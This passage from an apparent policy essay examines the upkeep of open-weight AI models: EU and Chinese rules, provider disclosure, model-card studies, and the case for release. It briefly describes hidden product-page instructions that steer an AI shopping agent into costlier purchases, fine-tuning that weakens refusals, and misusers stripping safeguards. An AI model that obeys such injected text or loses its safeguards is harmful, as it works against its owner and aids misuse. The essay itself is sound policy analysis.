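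One part of the Act, the duty to report exploited flaws, has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the duty also covers products on the market before December 2027. Because it applies only to flaws that attackers are known to be using, it would not necessarily have shortened the two months in which scanners could not detect Ollama's memory leak.

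The Act's preamble also refers to a separate EU directive on defective products, under which a manufacturer could be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates, even if it was not at fault.

### Whether weights alone are a product

The Act defines software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code". Its definitions do not mention model weights. Weights are numbers rather than code, so they arguably fall outside the definition of software.

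There is also a case for applying the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to model weights. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, under that guidance the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. People use downloaded weights this way, and some model repositories also include code. The Act also covers components that a company places on the market separately. But the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that the Commission may issue more guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

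Even if weights count as software, the obligation applies only if the developer supplies them commercially. Charging for them is one sign of this, and so is intending to make money another way, such as by selling other services through a software platform. A company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service might meet this test, while a university that releases a model for research probably would not.

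The Act treats free and open-source software as non-commercial if its manufacturer does not make money from it. Software counts as free and open-source only if its source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Weights released under a licence that forbids certain uses would probably not qualify, and it isn't clear what the "source code" of a set of weights would be.

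The duty to provide fixes also depends on the kind of fault. The Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities, which it defines as weaknesses that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A runtime that leaks other users' conversations clearly has one, and a model that can be tricked into sending private files to a stranger might too. The definition is much harder to apply to a model that gives its own user instructions for making a weapon, or to one that flatters people who are unwell. The strongest duty to provide fixes may therefore leave out much of what developers mean by AI safety.

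The Act generally does not cover a chatbot that people open in a web browser, because the software runs on the provider's computers. It does cover remote software if a product on the user's device needs it to work, as when a phone app depends on its maker's server.

### Stewards, volunteers and hosting sites

Some organisations support open-source projects without selling them. The Act calls such an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. Some software foundations qualify. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of flaws. A steward doesn't have to meet the five-year support period, and authorities can't fine it for breaking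 the Act.

Many projects will have no steward. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025), advice from an open-source security organisation, tells maintainers that nobody becomes a steward by default. People have no duties under the Act if they only contribute code to a project that someone else is responsible for, so a volunteer who corrects a prompt template can stop at any time.

Hosting open-source software on a public repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially. If weights are software, this would probably protect Hugging Face from having to repair the models it hosts, at least those under open-source licences.

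*The CRA is not about open source* (2026) criticises people who present the Act as government help for open-source security. It describes the Act as a product-safety law, like those for toys and machinery, in which open source appears as "an exemption, a component risk, a compliance contact, or a paperwork trail". This is a fair account of who has duties under the Act, but it gives little weight to the requirement that manufacturers share their fixes. If manufacturers comply, maintainers could receive fixes they would otherwise have to write themselves. Maintainers would still have to review and publish those fixes, and the Act doesn't make manufacturers pay for that work.

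### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says that a model capable of many tasks probably counts as general-purpose if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

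A common rule of thumb puts the training cost at six operations for each parameter and each token. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

**6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴**

Apertus is therefore well above the lower threshold but below the one for systemic risk.

Developers normally have to give technical documentation to companies that build on their general-purpose models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that models under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. Other open-weight models are not exempt, so a developer that restricts harmful uses in its licence may have more to document than one that allows any use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with EU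 copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*.

These duties mainly concern information, so an exempt developer can meet them without ever correcting its model. If it lost the exemption, it would have to produce more documents, but it would not have to support the model for years.

Developers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, even if they publish the weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they must evaluate and attack their own models to find weaknesses, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. An incident report could lead a developer to publish corrected weights, but the copies people already have would not change. None of these duties requires developers to provide fixes for a minimum number of years.

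The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the code recognises how hard it is to monitor open weights after release. The code therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about risks.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider. Tse and colleagues say this happens when the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidelines also give a rough threshold based on computing power, which mainly concerns fine-tuning.

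Most people who make derived models probably stay far below any such threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on 100 million tokens uses roughly 1/150,000 of the computing power the original developer used to train it on 15 trillion. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a test based on computing power could miss a change that matters for safety.

U.S. rules do not appear to fill this gap. California's frontier AI law requires developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Chae and colleagues. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open-weight models.

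### Voluntary frameworks in China

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. It covers only open models close to the most capable ones available. Because Z.AI is a developer, the framework could have been a natural place to promise long-term support.

The framework warns that a flaw in a popular model can spread to many applications, and that "open-weight updates only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them". But it doesn't recommend that developers publish fixes for any set period, or keep producing them at all. For the period after release, it mostly recommends ways to find out what has happened to a model, such as tracing derived models and sharing warnings about misuse. Developers can also watch for abuse of similar hosted models, since people may be misusing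 downloaded copies in the same way.

Under the framework, if a developer discovers after release that a model is too dangerous, the response must shift to the wider community of hosting sites, companies and other users. The framework does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model for a harmful purpose.

Its main practical suggestion is to find faults before anyone can download the weights. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then offered access through its own service and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the earlier stages, a developer can still correct the model for everyone at once. Releasing in stages gives the developer more time to find faults, but doesn't help fix those discovered a year after release.

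TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, TC260 wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. These recommendations would help users understand those risks and responsibilities, but could also leave them with most of the upkeep, since the summary mentions no duty on developers to provide fixes.

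### What customers of hosted models are told

Providers of hosted models can apply a fix for every customer, but they do not always tell customers what has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models through a paid API and seven that host models from several developers. They left out developers that only publish weights.

| Practice | Companies offering their own models |
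|---|---|
| Gives models a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Describes changes in how existing models behave | 3 of 9 |
| Points out changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one it tested for safety | 0 of 9 |

The third figure comes from the study's scores, but its text also gives the number as four. One researcher did the scoring, and another checked the evidence. A low score means the public could not see a practice, so some companies may do more privately.

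Whether an open-weight model gets fixed can depend on who runs it. DeepSeek's hosted model "deepseek-chat" kept the same name through ten documented releases in 19 months, and customers using that name automatically received each new version, better or worse. Groq, which hosts other companies' models, automatically moves requests for some old versions of Llama to newer ones. Its customers get updates much as users of a closed model do, even though Llama's weights are public.

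A hosted model also has an end date, which may differ between the companies that offer it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere stopped offering one version of its Command R model in September 2025, but Amazon kept serving it until August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall do not report whether the developers kept correcting these models in the meantime.

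Retiring a model doesn't commit the provider to fixing it first, so a provider could give a year's notice and repair nothing during that year. Retirement does at least end the use of a faulty closed model, whereas people who download weights need separate notice of when fixes will stop.

### What developers of open weights promise

The documents that accompany open weights cover what users may do much more than what developers will do for them. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% had a stated licence and 75.2% had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

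Those safety fields often contained only general warnings, such as that a model could produce harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. More popular models tend to get more commits, but their documentation was not more thorough. Documentation varied by developer instead. For example, model cards from Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

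Licences generally offer users little help if a model goes wrong. The most common licence in the study was Apache 2.0, which covered 223 models and supplies the work "as is", without a warranty. Acceptable-use policies restrict the user but do not commit the developer to repairs. Cooley warns companies that if they run an open-weight model themselves, they are responsible for managing its vulnerabilities and may lack the legal protection a hosted provider would offer. It advises them to plan for changes in a model's availability.

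Chae and colleagues did not check whether developers promised any period of support in the cards, and Abraham and Bucknall excluded releases without a hosted service, so neither study can show how many open-weight developers make such promises. Swiss AI, for example, has publicly promised a regularly updated filter for Apertus.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performs when people try to misuse it. They also want hosting sites to copy this information automatically to derived models. A developer could add the month and year when its fixes will end, as the Cyber Resilience Act will require for products. Adding the date would take almost no effort and would let a company check, before building on a model, whether support will last as long as its own product.

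### Duties and gaps

The table combines the rules in force or due to take effect with the voluntary practices described above. The entries on bare weights and derived models are interpretations, because no court has yet settled how the rules apply to them.

| Actor | Main duty | How long | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company selling a product that contains a model in the EU | Fix security flaws, including those in components; report flaws that attackers are using | At least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter; fixes required from December 2027 | Probably many harmful answers that are not security flaws |
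| Developer publishing only weights | Copyright policy and training summary if the model is general-purpose; duties under the Cyber Resilience Act are unclear | No clear period for fixes | Faults found after the developer has moved on |
| Developer of an open model with systemic risk | Evaluation, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No fixed number of years for fixes | Copies that people have already downloaded |
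| Maker of a derived model | A provider's duties, if the changes are significant | Depends on those duties | Small changes that weaken safety |
| Open-source steward | A cybersecurity policy and help with handling flaws | While it supports the project | Projects with no steward; there are no fines |
| Volunteer contributing to someone else's project | None under the Cyber Resilience Act | None | Everything, if the volunteer stops |
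| Site hosting open-source software | None to repair it merely because of hosting | None | Known faults in files that remain available |
| Provider of a hosted model | Its contracts and its own retirement policy, besides any legal duties | Usually until it retires the model | Changes it does not disclose |
| Company running its own copy | Its own security and privacy duties | As long as it uses the model | Repairs for which it lacks data, skills or rights |

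## Whether the decay of upkeep changes the case for release

A developer that only publishes weights may have no clear legal duty to fix them, and people may run a model long after its developer has lost interest. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore has to allow for faults that nobody will fix. How much those faults should count against release depends on how much the repairs would have helped and whether the person running a faulty copy wants it fixed.

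### No way to recall a release

The argument against release starts from the fact that a developer can't take back a model once it is released. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can delete a model, which stops many casual misusers, but determined people can still find a copy that someone has saved or uploaded elsewhere. Companies that have built the model into their products inherit its flaws. The developer can publish an update but can't guarantee that anyone will install it.

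Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI could withdraw its harmful GPT-4o update for everyone at once, but it could not recall copies of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not describe a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, so the example shows a loss of control but no resulting harm.

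Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the kinds of control a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including the ability to watch for abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and retire the model. Even a developer willing to fix a flaw may have no good patch. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, note that further training sometimes hides a flaw instead of removing it. They think a developer can be certain the flaw is gone only by retraining from scratch, which costs too much to do after every discovery.

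All of this would be true even if developers maintained their models forever. When they stop, the only additional loss is the protection their fixes would have given. In the invented example from earlier, fixes corrected an average fault in 12% of copies, so 12 more copies in every hundred would stay faulty if the developer stopped maintaining the model. If each fix reached 90% of copies instead of 30%, that number would be 36. Maintenance decay is therefore a strong objection to release only where users would have installed the fixes.

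### Accidents and misuse

Tse and colleagues separate accidents from misuse. In an accident, a model does harm although the person running it meant well, as when a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. In misuse, someone deliberately uses the model to do harm, for instance by having it write malicious software. When a corrected model is released, the clinic will want to switch to it, but the criminal can keep using the old one.

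Zingg and colleagues point out that this differs from most security flaws in ordinary software. People who install a patch usually protect themselves, and each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. But if a model will help someone build a weapon, the likely victims have never run the model. Users who install a fix don't protect those victims, because the attacker isn't using their copies.

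Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 organisations run a model with a fault that causes one accident a year for every 1,000 copies, and that 50 determined criminals use the same model.

| Organisations' copies with the fix | Accidents a year | Criminals who can still use an unfixed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 12% | 88 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 |

Good upkeep could prevent most of the accidents. It would hardly affect the criminals, since each of them needs only one unfixed copy.

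Some deliberate attacks belong with accidents here, because they harm the person running the model. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a seller who hides instructions on a product page so that an AI shopping agent buys a more expensive item. The agent's owner has a strong reason to install a fix, so upkeep matters a great deal.

Many would-be misusers lack the skill or motivation to remove a model's safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues, so fixing the version that most people download could still stop some of them. Some well-meaning users, however, may reject a fix that makes the model less useful to them. In the Hugging Face thread *More refusals than 5.2*, a user praises Z.AI's GLM-5.3 but complains that it refuses more requests than the previous version. Such a user might stay on the old version and miss the new one's security fixes. Developers could avoid some of this by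 publishing security fixes separately from changes to what a model refuses.

### What a release adds to existing risk

Supporters of release often reply that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company applied this standard to its model Inkling. It trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Because the test assumed that misusers would remove the safeguards, its result doesn't depend on anyone maintaining them.

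The same reasoning weakens the example of gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. If OpenAI had been able to recall gpt-oss-120b, someone seeking to misuse it could have switched to either of the other two.

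The case for releasing a model can depend on which other model it is compared with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.AI's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. Its release therefore looks less dangerous when compared with Mythos 5 than with Kimi K3. The comparison with Kimi K3 matters more for misuse, because Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register before using their strongest hacking models.

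Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable. If each release raised the total risk by 5%, ten releases would raise it by 63%.

A related reply is that old models matter less as better ones appear. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Misusers will soon have a better model to download, so an unfixed flaw in last year's model will add little to what they can do. But an old model can still matter when newer ones are more restricted. Offenders continued to use models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, perhaps partly because Stability AI had filtered the training data for its later models.

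Neither reply works as well for accidents. A clinic's old chatbot gives the same bad advice however good the newest models are. If the developer had kept the weights private, the clinic might have used a hosted model whose provider fixed the fault, and in that case poor upkeep is a real drawback of the release. But if the clinic would have used another neglected open-weight model, the release has made little difference.

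### Outside help, hosted models and hidden use

Outsiders can study open weights, so someone is more likely to find a flaw. Thinking Machines says that researchers learned much of what they know about how easily refusals fail from open weights. Outsiders can also make some repairs. On the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, a user proposed a change to make its prompt template work in llama.cpp. Fixing the issues in another thread there, titled "Behavioral problems", might well require new weights.

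Zingg and colleagues doubt that many reviewers help models as much as they help open-source software, because flaws in weights are much harder to find and repair. A flaw that researchers publish but cannot fix may even help attackers. Open weights can still be useful for defence. Guardrails prevented leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate a break-in, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such uses are a good reason to release a model, but they don't ensure that anyone will maintain it.

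Hosted models have their own drawbacks. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that providers may change them without documenting it, so researchers cannot repeat an earlier study. Customers can also lose access to a model, and Zingg and colleagues cite the U.S. government's temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Open weights protect users from both problems because nobody else can change or remove their copy, but this also means that nobody else can repair it. A hospital with engineers who can test and install updates may reasonably prefer open weights, while a small clinic without such engineers may be safer with a hosted model.

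The last reply is that restricting release drives people to places where nobody can see what they are doing. Gomes (2026) argues this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, using evidence from similar restrictions. U.S. authorities broke up a network that had smuggled advanced chips worth at least $160 million despite export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example involves people looking for model weights that a developer has withheld.

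Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a closer example, since an unaffiliated copy was soon getting about half as many downloads as the original had. But Runway had already published that model. If a developer never publishes the weights, people can't copy them unless someone steals or leaks them. Users may switch to a rival's model, which could be better or worse maintained. The argument is therefore stronger against deleting a published model than against withholding a new one. Gomes thinks that combining restrictions with alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, would keep more use where someone can check it, but would prefer to let weights spread widely and build safeguards into the hardware that runs them.

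In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm, on the scale of mass casualties, much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Poor upkeep alone would rarely meet that standard, since accidents with a neglected model are usually smaller and spread among many users. Neglect is a better argument for attaching conditions to a release than for preventing it.

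### Comparing the policy options

The table compares six policies for reducing the harm from poor upkeep. The entries are judgements based on the evidence about software and models, since no study has tested the policies against one another.

| Policy | Fix supply | Fix uptake | Fix persistence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that need no later fix | Fewer fixes needed | Every copy starts with the safeguard | Improves for some kinds of knowledge | Lost knowledge that has legitimate uses |
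| Staged release | More fixes before release | Every public copy includes those fixes | Little change | Delay and vetting of early users |
| Declared support period | Improves until the end date | Small gain, if users plan ahead | Little change | Staff and chips for old models |
| Named successor as maintainer | Can continue after the developer leaves | Improves if the successor controls the original page | Little change | Sharing data and rights, and the risk of a bad successor |
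| Security notices on hosting sites | Little change | Improves | Small gain, if makers of derived models retest them | Tracing derived models and checking reports |
| Funding for runtimes | Improves for code and templates | Improves, since one update can cover many models | Runtime fixes survive changes to the weights | Continuing payments |

Only the first two can do much to stop determined misusers, because they take effect before anyone has a copy. The main safeguard of the first kind is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which has held up well in experiments on biological knowledge. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking because, as Casper and colleagues note, harmful and defensive skills are closely intertwined.

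GLM-5.3 is a useful test of staged release. When Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later co-wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a disinterested observer.

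The two-week delay let Z.AI correct faults before the public downloaded the weights, and it gave defenders some time to repair their own software. Z.AI listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is short when half of affected projects can take almost 14 months to install a patch. The delay also did not end the argument about the model's hacking skills. In late September, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic sells competing closed models, but Z.AI itself had acknowledged it could not control how people used the weights once they were public.

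A longer staged release could include a period in which customers train their own versions on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, points out that the provider can still monitor use and revoke access then. The provider could also correct the original model, though customers might have to retrain their versions. The company has not yet decided what evidence a model should need to move to the next stage. Özcan and colleagues would likewise make each step towards openness depend on demonstrated safety.

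The value of a declared support period depends on how long people use the model. Suppose that everyone downloads a model on its release date and that people stop using half of the remaining copies every 24 months. One year of support would cover only 29% of the total time people spend running the model. Two years would cover half, and five years, the minimum that EU law will set for many commercial products, would cover 82%. A large company might be able to afford a long commitment, but requiring one might stop a university from releasing a model at all. A university could instead promise only template fixes and warnings, which cost much less than new weights.

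Some developers already make part of such a commitment. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Thinking Machines invites researchers to report flaws and says it will work with them on repairs.

A developer could name a successor in advance and give it what Idiap lacked after Coqui closed, including control of the original page and the right to relicense the weights. The developer would have to choose carefully, because someone who can upload corrected weights under a trusted name can also upload malicious ones. The successor would also need money for retraining, so this policy is most realistic for small models and for the templates and code around larger ones.

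Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory telling website owners to upgrade. A hosting site could do the same for a model and send the notice to the makers of known derived models. The decision is harder when nobody is going to fix the fault, because a notice would let users stop using the model or add a filter but would also alert attackers. Runtimes could also check each model against a public list of faulty files when loading it, which would reach users who never return to the hosting site. Someone would have to maintain that list, and modified copies would need their own entries.

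**Funding for runtimes.** This would pay for work that many users share, and a company could start funding it without any model developer's cooperation. Runtime maintainers could use the money to answer security reports faster, label security updates clearly and make automatic updates safe. They could also include a filter that is on by default. Tse and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can easily bypass such filters, but that the filters still help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated misusers. Funding a runtime can't remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, but it could protect many well-meaning users whose models no longer have a maintainer.
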